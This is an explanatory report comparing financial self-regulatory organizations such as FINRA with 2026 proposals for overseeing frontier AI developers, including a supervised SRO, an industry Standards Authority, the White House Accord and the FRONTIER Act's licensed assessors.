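# Government-Supervised Self-Regulatory Organizations as Models for Overseeing Frontier AI

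## What is a supervised self-regulatory organization?

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run wholly or partly by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members. In a supervised SRO, a government agency can approve, reject or overturn those rules and the penalties for breaking them. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit organization that oversees the country's stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. Private oversight also takes quite different forms, such as laboratories that certify electrical equipment, accreditors that inspect hospitals, and private firms that governments in the European Union designate to assess products.

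This regulatory model entered the American debate on artificial intelligence in 2026, when Thomas (2026) proposed in a Lawfare essay, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, that Congress require the largest AI companies to join an industry-run body under a new agency. These companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, though legal definitions differ. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable, broadly adaptable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, but acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for regulators to use. A model evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, such as whether it can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon, and how reliably people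 can control it.

### Four tasks

The term "self-regulation" covers bodies with very unequal powers. A private overseer may write rules, examine firms or products for compliance, certify that a person, product or firm meets a standard, and punish violations, but few do all four.

FINRA says it writes rules for more than 3,250 member firms, examines them, enforces both federal securities law and its own rules, and runs the industry's licensing and registration system. Wendorf's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA)* also describes the qualifying exams that securities professionals must pass and penalties that range from fines to expulsion. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade, so an expelled firm can no longer do so.

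A product certifier has a narrower job. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, recognizes private laboratories, called nationally recognized testing laboratories (NRTLs), to certify equipment. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*, these laboratories test products, let manufacturers put a certification mark on them, and do follow-up inspections of production. Many of the test standards come from separate standards organizations, and OSHA decides which standards are appropriate. OSHA also handles punishment. Its inspectors look for the mark in workplaces and can penalize an employer whose equipment lacks a required approval.

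A legislature can therefore delegate one regulatory task and keep the rest. In *Responsive Regulation*, a standard work on mixing public and private regulation, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) divide regulation into legislative, executive and judicial functions, and argue that a government can delegate the writing of rules without delegating their enforcement. A proposal for private oversight of AI developers involves at least as many separate choices. For example, someone might reasonably trust an industry body to design tests but not to decide penalties.

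### From voluntary codes to direct regulation

*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) describes the term as covering everything from private arrangements without legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. The government's role grows along this range.

Voluntary codes, which firms often adopt to keep the government away, are at one end of the range. Aram Gavoor, a law professor quoted in an approving City Journal essay, names that motive openly. Such codes are weak because a firm that dislikes the rules can stay out, as the history of American stockbroking shows. After the crash of 1929, dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges tried to repair their reputation with a committee on good practice. A national voluntary association, the Investment Bankers Conference, succeeded it in 1936, but only 1,700 of the country's 6,000 securities dealers joined, according to the SEC's *Concept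 Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004). The SEC thought the trade was too scattered to regulate directly, and it agreed with leading investment bankers that an association needed official legal status to do the job. Congress provided that status in the Maloney Act of 1938, which created registered securities associations, the category FINRA belongs to.

The AI industry has its own voluntary association, the Frontier Model Forum. In April 2026, Thomas counted every major frontier laboratory except xAI among its members, a much higher rate of participation than the bankers' voluntary association had. But the Forum has no statutory authority, and a laboratory can leave.

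Supervised SROs come next on the scale, then licensed certifiers. Licensed certifiers are closer to direct regulation because the government controls the standards and penalties and delegates only the checking. At the far end, an agency's own staff do all the work. Real systems combine these arrangements (the SEC also examines brokers), and the usual labels don't cover every option. When the SEC reviewed its system in 2004, it sought comment on options including a single regulator run by the industry, a single regulator outside the industry, and regulation by the SEC itself.

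| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | The firms or their association | The firms or their association | No one with legal power |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each firm, with agency approval | The firm's own inspectors, whom the agency audits | The firm, with the state behind it |
| Supervised SRO, such as FINRA | The SRO, with agency approval | The SRO, and sometimes the agency | The SRO, subject to agency review |
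| Licensed certifier, such as an NRTL | Standards organizations; the agency decides which standards count | The certifier | The agency |
| Direct regulation | The agency | The agency | The agency, through the courts where necessary |

### Enforced self-regulation

The second row of the table is an idea of the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) argued that detailed government rules bring delay, cost and red tape and discourage innovation, but that it is naive to trust companies to regulate themselves. He argued that companies may be better able than the government to police their own conduct but are not necessarily more willing.

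Under his remedy, the government compels each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances. After citizens' groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. It may not approve rules that fall below the legislature's minimum. The company then pays for an independent internal inspection group, and government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent, efficient and tough. If management overrules the group, the group's director must tell the agency. Failing to do so is a crime. Anyone who breaks an approved rule faces punishment by law, even though the company wrote the rule.

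Ayres and Braithwaite justify letting rules differ between firms with an argument borrowed from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A firm obeys a standard as long as compliance costs less than the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the loss that follows. Tightening the standard raises the cost of compliance steeply but leaves the expected penalty roughly unchanged. Firms that still comply do better, but others stop complying and risk the penalty, and past some point the industry's overall performance can fall. That point differs between a firm with an old plant and a firm about to build one. An agency that can ask more of the firms with low compliance costs may therefore protect the public better than any uniform rule would.

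A supervised SRO is related to this scheme but not identical to it. Ayres and Braithwaite reserved "enforced self-regulation" for bargains between the state and single firms, and used "coregulation" for an industry association under government oversight. The theory did not produce the American system, since the Maloney Act predates Braithwaite's article by 44 years. In both arrangements, privately written rules gain legal force from public approval, with public enforcement in reserve. The voluntary safety frameworks that AI laboratories now write for themselves resemble Braithwaite's first step, but without the approval or the penalties.

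### The case for delegation

Congress chose delegation in the 1930s largely to save money and staff. According to the SEC's summary of the legislative record, lawmakers expected a purely governmental system to need a much larger commission, more branch offices and a great deal of public spending. Some evidence suggests that private inspectors did inspect a larger share of firms. Braithwaite reported that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while SEC inspectors reached 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association in 1969. These figures cover two different groups of firms and do not measure how thorough the inspections were. More recently, in *Why do we need self-regulatory organizations?*, Cook, who ran FINRA at the time and had an interest in the answer, wrote that either FINRA or the SEC examines every member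 firm at least once in four years, and credited industry funding.

The second argument is expertise, which Braithwaite supported with fieldwork. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters came twice a year without warning and stayed for more than a week. The government's health department sent one inspector for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance. Insiders could also use methods that the law denied to officials. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff were recording weak samples as full strength, so he slipped understrength product into the tests to see whether they would report it. These examples support the claim that insiders can find more than government inspectors. They are weaker evidence that an association of competitors would, because these inspectors worked for the company they inspected and Braithwaite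 was describing some of the more reputable firms.

A supervised SRO can also change its rules quickly. Thomas points out that minor changes to a financial SRO's rules take effect on publication, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, and that a full revision often takes a few months. Legislatures are rarely that fast, and Thomas thinks AI testing rules will need frequent updates as models improve. He also expects an industry-funded body to pay market wages, since government salary limits wouldn't apply. That could matter a good deal because most of the people who can judge a model's risks work for the companies that build them, though he gives no figures for what such a body would have to pay.

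Industry funding is a weaker argument for self-regulation than it first appears, because firms still have to pay for the oversight. FINRA lists the absence of taxpayer money among the advantages of its model, but Ayres and Braithwaite called compulsory self-regulation a hidden tax combined with hidden spending. A legislature short of cash may choose self-regulation even where public inspectors would do the same work for less money. Ayres and Braithwaite thought public inspectors would often be the better choice for industries of small firms, which struggle to maintain their own independent experts, and for industries where inspectors usefully carry good ideas from one firm to the next.

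### The case against delegation

The main objection to SROs is conflict of interest. An SRO serves the businesses it regulates, and they may fund it, sit on its board and know its staff. At worst the result is regulatory capture, in which an overseer favors the firms it oversees at the public's expense. In 2004 the SEC listed the likely symptoms: too few rules, rules aimed at the wrong targets, and half-hearted enforcement against members. Its Special Study of 1961–1963, which followed market manipulation scandals at the American Stock Exchange, had already concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members and falter unless the SEC watches them closely.

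This problem is worse when an exchange depends on a few members for its income. In 2003 a single member supplied about 47 percent of the National Stock Exchange's transaction charges, up from 29 percent a year earlier. Such an exchange risks a large part of its income whenever it disciplines its biggest customer. The SEC treated such figures as anecdotal and did not claim that they proved lax enforcement. They are still worrying for anyone designing an AI body, which Thomas estimates would have perhaps a dozen members.

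Writing the rules gives the industry a less visible form of influence. Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that a company's lawyers would spend more time on the wording of its rules than any government employee could, and that some loopholes would go unnoticed. They had no satisfactory answer, noting only that companies also find loopholes in government rules and that simpler rules may leave fewer.

An SRO is also less accountable than a government agency. Legislators can cut an agency's budget or summon its head, and voters can replace the legislators. Legislators can't cut the budget of an SRO funded by industry fees, though its defenders count that independence as a strength. FINRA points to its board, which has a majority of public members, to SEC approval of its rules, and to a review every three years by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body. That review covers the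 SEC's oversight of FINRA, so it examines FINRA only indirectly. Thomas, who favors the model, acknowledges complaints that FINRA is not transparent enough and that the people it investigates lack protections like the Fifth Amendment right to refuse to give self-incriminating testimony.

In 2004 the SEC judged that the self-regulatory system had, on the whole, worked well for investors, industry and government. That judgment deserves some weight because the SEC had also documented the system's failures. But the SEC was assessing a system it supervises, and it would have had to take over the work itself if it had concluded otherwise.

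### Five questions for any private overseer

The arguments on both sides depend heavily on how a particular body is set up. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who authorizes it? A statute can make membership compulsory, as it does for brokers. An agency can instead recognize any applicant that qualifies, and take another look later: OSHA makes its laboratories apply for renewal every five years.

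2. Who pays it? Member fees create dependence on the largest members. Fees for individual inspections create a client-pays conflict, the incentive to be lenient that arises when the inspected party chooses and pays its inspector. OSHA requires its laboratories to be completely independent of manufacturers, and also tells manufacturers to approach one or more laboratories for a price.

3. Who writes its rules? The answer may be the body itself, the government, or a third organization that neither inspects nor punishes.

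4. Who can overrule it? In the United States this is partly a constitutional matter. The private nondelegation doctrine forbids private bodies to hold binding regulatory power without government control, which is why Thomas would give his proposed agency the final say over rules and penalties. A power to overrule does little, however, if the agency lacks the staff or the knowledge to use it.

5. Who answers for its mistakes? Delegation multiplies the candidates. If a certified machine injures a worker, the blame could fall on the manufacturer, the laboratory, the authors of the test standard or the agency that recognized the laboratory. OSHA states that its recognition of a laboratory is no endorsement of the equipment the laboratory certifies. Unless the law settles in advance who pays compensation and who can lose a license, each of them can point to another.

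## What bodies have been proposed for frontier AI?

A law student proposed a FINRA for artificial intelligence in April 2026, and by July the Treasury Secretary had reportedly helped develop a version of it. In the meantime, the government had tried regulating models one at a time. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Thomas (2026) remarked in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that neither the developers nor, it seemed, the government thought this improvised approach was working.

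The designs differ mainly on whether AI developers should write the rules. Thomas, Google and the Treasury would let them do so under a federal supervisor. A bipartisan House bill and a California law rely on outside assessors instead. By the start of December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the federal designs, and three laboratories had begun planning a body of their own.

### Opt-in certifiers

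The policy analyst Dean Ball published an early design in 2025. The government would certify private governing bodies, and each developer could join one or none. Those that joined would receive a shield against legal liability. Thomas, who discusses the model under the name "private governance", compares the certified bodies to competing stock exchanges. The government's main sanction would be to decertify a whole body, which would remove the shield even from members that did nothing wrong. Firms would therefore have an incentive to choose a body with strict rules and to monitor one another.

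Thomas objects that the plan also allows small bodies for niche applications, where a firm would have few peers to fear. A minimum size would fix that, but he thinks the result would effectively be an SRO without public rulemaking or any way for the government to set standards before something goes wrong. The opt-in is probably the bigger weakness. A liability shield is only as valuable as the lawsuits it prevents, and Thomas argues in the same essay that laboratories will give little weight to the threat of lawsuits over a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would leave them unable to pay. If he's right, the shield gives developers the least reason to opt in when the risks are catastrophic.

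### Thomas's supervised SRO

Thomas would make membership compulsory by statute, but his two 2026 essays differ on who would have to join. In April he suggested a threshold that combined computing power, revenue and research spending. In July he settled on any entity that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which only a handful of models on the market reach. He concedes that this number measures the scale of training and not what the model can do. The supervising agency would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. Thomas doesn't want the SRO to control the threshold, because existing members could set it to their own advantage.

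Thomas also changed his mind about the supervisor. His April essay called for a new agency, but by July he thought one could take years to set up. He proposed building the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. The supervisor would take over CAISI's evaluations of models before release and its coordination with other agencies. The rest of CAISI's work would stay with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but does not regulate. Since the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the party in power, and he relies on the SRO's board for independence.

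Thomas's proposal for rulemaking combines two existing arrangements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a given matter, but according to Thomas it can't punish an inadequate response. The SEC can add to or delete the rules of the SROs it supervises. The agency he proposes could request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO failed to deliver. He thinks this threat is necessary because an SRO left alone would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. The agency would also have to approve every SRO rule before it took effect.

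The April essay illustrates enforcement with a hypothetical case. A laboratory trains a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. It must then submit the results of further safety tests before release, and if they are poor, it must add safeguards or withhold the model. If the laboratory releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend it and fine the company, and if the SRO does nothing, the agency can sue. The July version extends the tests to models that a developer uses only internally. It also leaves suspensions and large fines mostly to the agency, while the SRO handles examinations and lighter penalties such as extra testing. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the agency, then to a federal court.

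The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. In April, Thomas had proposed charging the laboratories fees. The newer plan only partly covers accountability for mistakes. The agency could penalize the SRO for neglecting its duty to enforce, and a safety officer who signed off on an evaluation might need a personal license from the SRO. Thomas doesn't settle who would compensate victims if a model that passed every test caused harm.

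Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without a vote on them. Cloud companies could not offer a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified the American version. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to regulate because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. The agency could keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed testing, and a company deploying one would attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get around these measures, and expects the rules to reach businesses better than private users.

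Compulsory membership needs an act of Congress, but Thomas describes a way to start without one. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then limit their purchases to companies that followed standards CAISI had approved.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency an SRO's advantages, namely high salaries, industry funding and faster rulemaking. But he argues that Congress has never done so for a direct regulator and has repeatedly done so for SROs. Because this argument rests on Congress's past behavior, a reader who thinks AI is alarming enough to change that behavior has less reason to want an SRO.

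### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June 2026. In its white paper, Google proposed a body modeled on FINRA, which it called a "FARO". Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models too. For the long run, it favored reciprocity, with each country testing its own companies' models and recognizing other countries' approvals.

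Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed in July with a personal essay proposing a standards body funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. He told the news site Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year. Developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, and this would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. A voluntary start avoids waiting for Congress, but a laboratory racing a competitor could skip the review while the body was still establishing itself.

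Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator of frontier AI, which would be modeled on FINRA and report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. The SEC knows more about supervising SROs than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise to evaluate a model for biological or cyber threats and the arrangements for handling classified information that this work requires. Without that expertise, the SEC would have to rely on the body it was supervising to judge the tests.

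In all three versions, the authority would come from the federal government, and Hassabis explicitly says the industry should pay. The versions give little detail beyond that. Thomas complained at the end of July that the proposals so far did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer contested a finding.

### The laboratories' Standards Authority

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier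 AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

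The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The organizers want it to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. They had not decided who could join or whether it should test models itself. CAISI already does some of that work, though some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources for all of it. The working group discussed well-known candidates for the leadership, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

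The organizers modeled the planned Authority on FINRA, but it would have no statute or supervising agency behind it, and nobody has described what it could do to a company that broke its rules. It is closer to the bankers' voluntary association of 1936, which most securities dealers never joined. The Authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, a decision Thomas wanted to keep away from the members. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to fall under the first round but could later. 李 also reports that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry that would make it hard for competitors, especially open-source developers, to help set the standards.

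The Authority should count as a plan until one of the companies announces otherwise. At the end of September, its founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump published a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed it. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had reportedly helped to block the executive order. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists the accord's four voluntary commitments. Each company should monitor its models with internal controls during training and deployment, and set up an internal team to oversee those controls. An outside party should independently assess the company's safety practices. An independent board committee should receive reports from both the internal and outside evaluators.

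The four commitments do not create an overseer. They set no common standard for the assessment, require no license for the assessor and impose no penalty on a company that ignores a bad report. The reports go to the company's own directors, so the public and the government may never learn their contents. The Center for AI Safety judged that the commitments went little further than frontier developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

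The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may be the more important part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that cooperating to slow development might require a government waiver of antitrust law, and someone has already sued four of the laboratories for allegedly agreeing to hold back their products. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the Accord could work as such a waiver in practice, though a court might disagree. The document also raises the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

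### Outside assessors without an SRO

California has taken a different approach with SB 813. In the version Thomas described in April 2026, a state commission sets standards and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors whose approval gives a developer some protection from liability. The bill became law later that year. Thomas objected that developers have no direct part in setting the standards, so the state loses their knowledge, and that participation is voluntary, so a company that prefers to cut corners can decline. The 2025 text of AB 1405, a separate California measure, would require auditors to enroll with a state agency that also takes complaints about their conduct.

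The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It developed out of a draft they released in June, under which the director of CAISI would license the IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

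Duties under the bill grow with the size of the company, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending must also retain a licensed IVO, which has access to unredacted records at any time. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

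A model counts as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. An assessor can measure some of that risk with tests, but weighing it against a model's possible benefits to medicine or science is a political judgment, and the bill would leave much of that judgment to a private firm.

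Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an applicant for an assessor's license would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate before granting the license. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for all assessments. This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the assessor, rather than the company being assessed, writes the rules.

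The developer hires the IVO, so the client-pays conflict remains. The bill tries to limit it by requiring applicants to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding, and by having Congress's audit body report every year on whether the IVOs are still independent. The strongest safeguard is that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it has verified turn out to be too dangerous, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a good reason to report bad news, but also a reason to protect themselves by adding excessive recommendations, which could make the important ones easy to miss.

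That safeguard works only if the government can tell when an IVO is wrong. Thomas raised this problem with "regulatory markets", an older proposal in which a government-organized expert group licenses private auditors. Thomas argued that the group would have to run its own tests to check the auditors' results, duplicating their work. The bill may not provide the staff for that; a critique on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

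An IVO could not stop a model by itself, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for other breaches. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which might have ruled out some of the summer's improvised pressure.

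Two laboratories also favored designs without an SRO. Anthropic's legislative proposal relies on outside assessors and, as Thomas notes, covers developers based on combined financial triggers rather than computing power. OpenAI preferred to strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint would also write recent state laws into federal law and then bar states from adopting different rules.

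### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act had five sponsors from both parties in September, when LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version on the 19th. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no legislative text had followed. The revision would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, whereas the original would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers.

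The changes to the bill would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him, which would leave the bill without the Republican author it might need, because the president can still veto it. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

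Other members of Congress prefer to give the government direct power. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July with Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing and auditing, and three other House members have outlined a SAFE AI Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

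California may act sooner. On 18 November the state released a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom. It recommends independent monitors for the laboratories, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. If he succeeds, California could have its own inspectors before the federal government chooses a supervisor.

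| Design | Who authorizes it? | Who pays? | Who writes the rules? | Who can overrule it? | Who answers for mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's opt-in certifiers (2025) | Government certifies several bodies; developers choose whether to join | Presumably the members | Each certified body | Government, by decertifying the body | Every member of a decertified body, which loses its liability shield |
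| Thomas's SRO (July 2026 version) | Congress; membership compulsory | Sellers of computing power, through a levy | The SRO, with agency approval | The agency, then federal courts | The SRO, to the agency; licensed safety officers personally |
| Google, Hassabis and Treasury versions | Federal government | Industry | The industry body | A federal supervisor; the SEC in the Treasury version | Largely unspecified |
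| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The founding companies | Not announced | The Authority | No one with legal power | Not announced |
| White House Accord (signed) | The six signatories | Presumably each company | Each company, with joint standards to follow | No outside body | Each company, to its own board |
| California's SB 813 (law; April 2026 version shown) | State licenses assessors; developers choose whether to use them | Presumably the developer | A state commission | The commission | The assessor, to the commission |
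| FRONTIER Act (introduced; under revision) | Commerce Department licenses assessors; the largest developers must retain one | The developer | The assessor, with department approval and minimum rules | The department; courts for emergency orders | The developer through fines; the assessor through loss of its license |

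## How does FINRA regulate brokers, and who regulates FINRA?

FINRA is the model for several of the bodies proposed for AI. Federal law lets the SEC correct FINRA at almost every step, but FINRA and its predecessor still missed two of the largest frauds in American history, and in the 1990s the predecessor failed to stop its members from overcharging investors.

### The legal chain

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC but left the stock exchanges largely in charge of their own members. In 1938, the Maloney Act extended this approach to dealers who traded off the exchanges. An association of dealers could register with the SEC if it was able to enforce the law against its members, gave them fair representation and disciplined them by fair procedures. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New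 York Stock Exchange and took the name FINRA.

Membership was voluntary at first, but Congress made it expensive to stay out. The NASD could forbid its members to give non-members a trade discount, so a dealer who didn't join had to buy at the public's price. Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, according to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy. Hoefer thinks an AI body could also start with voluntary membership. It would need an inducement as strong as the dealers' discount, and the liability shields and federal purchasing rules in the current proposals may be too weak.

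The SEC originally expected to use its powers rarely. William O. Douglas, an early chairman, said that "Government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to a Cato Institute essay, this arrangement broke down as the SROs' performance fell short, and Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975.

The SEC approves a FINRA rule change only if the change is consistent with the Exchange Act. It also reviews the penalties FINRA imposes. If FINRA breaks the law or fails to enforce it, the SEC can censure FINRA, restrict its activities, remove its officers or revoke its registration. The milder sanctions are more credible threats than revocation, which is hard to imagine because the SEC would then have to oversee thousands of brokers itself.

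The SEC can also take work back from SROs. FINRA and the exchanges jointly run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in American stocks and options. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of it, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The SEC concluded that spreading control across 29 SROs had made the system hard to administer. Its chairman noted that operating costs had reached nearly $250 million a year before recent cuts. The SEC intends to pay its share of the costs with money from Congress, so it would give up the industry funding that usually counts in favor of an SRO.

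### Members, money and the board

FINRA counted 3,184 member firms in 2025, 2,832 of them small. It also counted 639,723 registered representatives, the people it licenses to work for those firms. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts its net revenue at $1.74 billion. About 60 percent of its operating revenue came from regulatory fees, which depend on factors such as a firm's income, staff and trading volume. The rest came from charges for services such as qualifying exams, and from contract work, including regulatory work for exchanges. That year FINRA gave its members $150 million in rebates and cut its staff from about 4,200 to 3,700, partly through a voluntary buyout.

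Fines brought in $77.6 million, less than 5 percent of net revenue. That figure includes $3.4 million in illegal profits that offenders had to give up, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. FINRA assumes no fine revenue in its operating budget and does not base staff pay on fines. These rules remove a temptation to fine firms for the money. FINRA also ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers, barred 187 people from the industry and expelled one firm.

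It's hard to tell from case counts and fines whether enforcement is weakening. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22 percent fewer than in 2024, as reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Total fines rose by $11.6 million, but a single $26 million fine against the retail broker Robinhood made up a third of the total. Two outside reviewers hired by FINRA, the law professor Paul Eckert and the former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes, have since recommended clearer enforcement standards and stronger communication with firms. According to National Law Review's *Client Alert*, these recommendations may lead FINRA to correct more problems before they become formal cases. If so, the number of cases will be an even poorer measure of how well brokers behave.

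FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a broker or an SRO, but may have had one in the past. The current public governors include former executives of Piper Sandler and Morgan Stanley, as well as two former directors of the SEC division that supervises trading. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-size and large firms, and the board appoints the other governors. The chair, Scott Curtis, is the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, whose brokerage business FINRA regulates.

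### How a rule changes

A recent change to the day trading rules shows how the process works. FINRA used to limit how often customers with less than $25,000 in a margin account, which lets them borrow from their broker, could day trade (buy and sell the same security within a day). FINRA asked for public comments on this rule in October 2024, and its board approved a replacement in September 2025.

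The proposal then needed the SEC's approval. FINRA filed it on 29 December 2025 and later amended it (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing*, 2026). The SEC approved the amended version on 14 April 2026, without waiting for comments on the amendment. Customers with accounts of any size must now have enough equity in them to cover their risks at any given moment (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Approves Plan Removing Day-Trading Limit for Investors*, 2026). FINRA (2026) set 4 June as the effective date and gave firms that needed more time until 20 October 2027.

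The change took about 19 months from the first request for comments to the effective date, and some firms have another 16 months to comply. The SEC's part took three and a half months, which fits Thomas's claim that SROs can revise their rules within months, but that estimate leaves out the work before the filing. An AI body on the same timetable might not finish a testing rule until several generations of models had been replaced.

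Retail brokers welcomed the new rule, and a Robinhood executive currently sits on FINRA's board. The rule may still be a good one, since it also gave small investors more freedom to trade. SEC approval is supposed to ensure that rules that suit FINRA's members also protect their customers.

### How a disciplinary case works

A case can start with a routine examination, a surveillance alert, a customer's complaint or a report from the broker's own employer. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 examinations of firms it selected by risk. It also completed or was still conducting more than 6,500 examinations and investigations into specific concerns.

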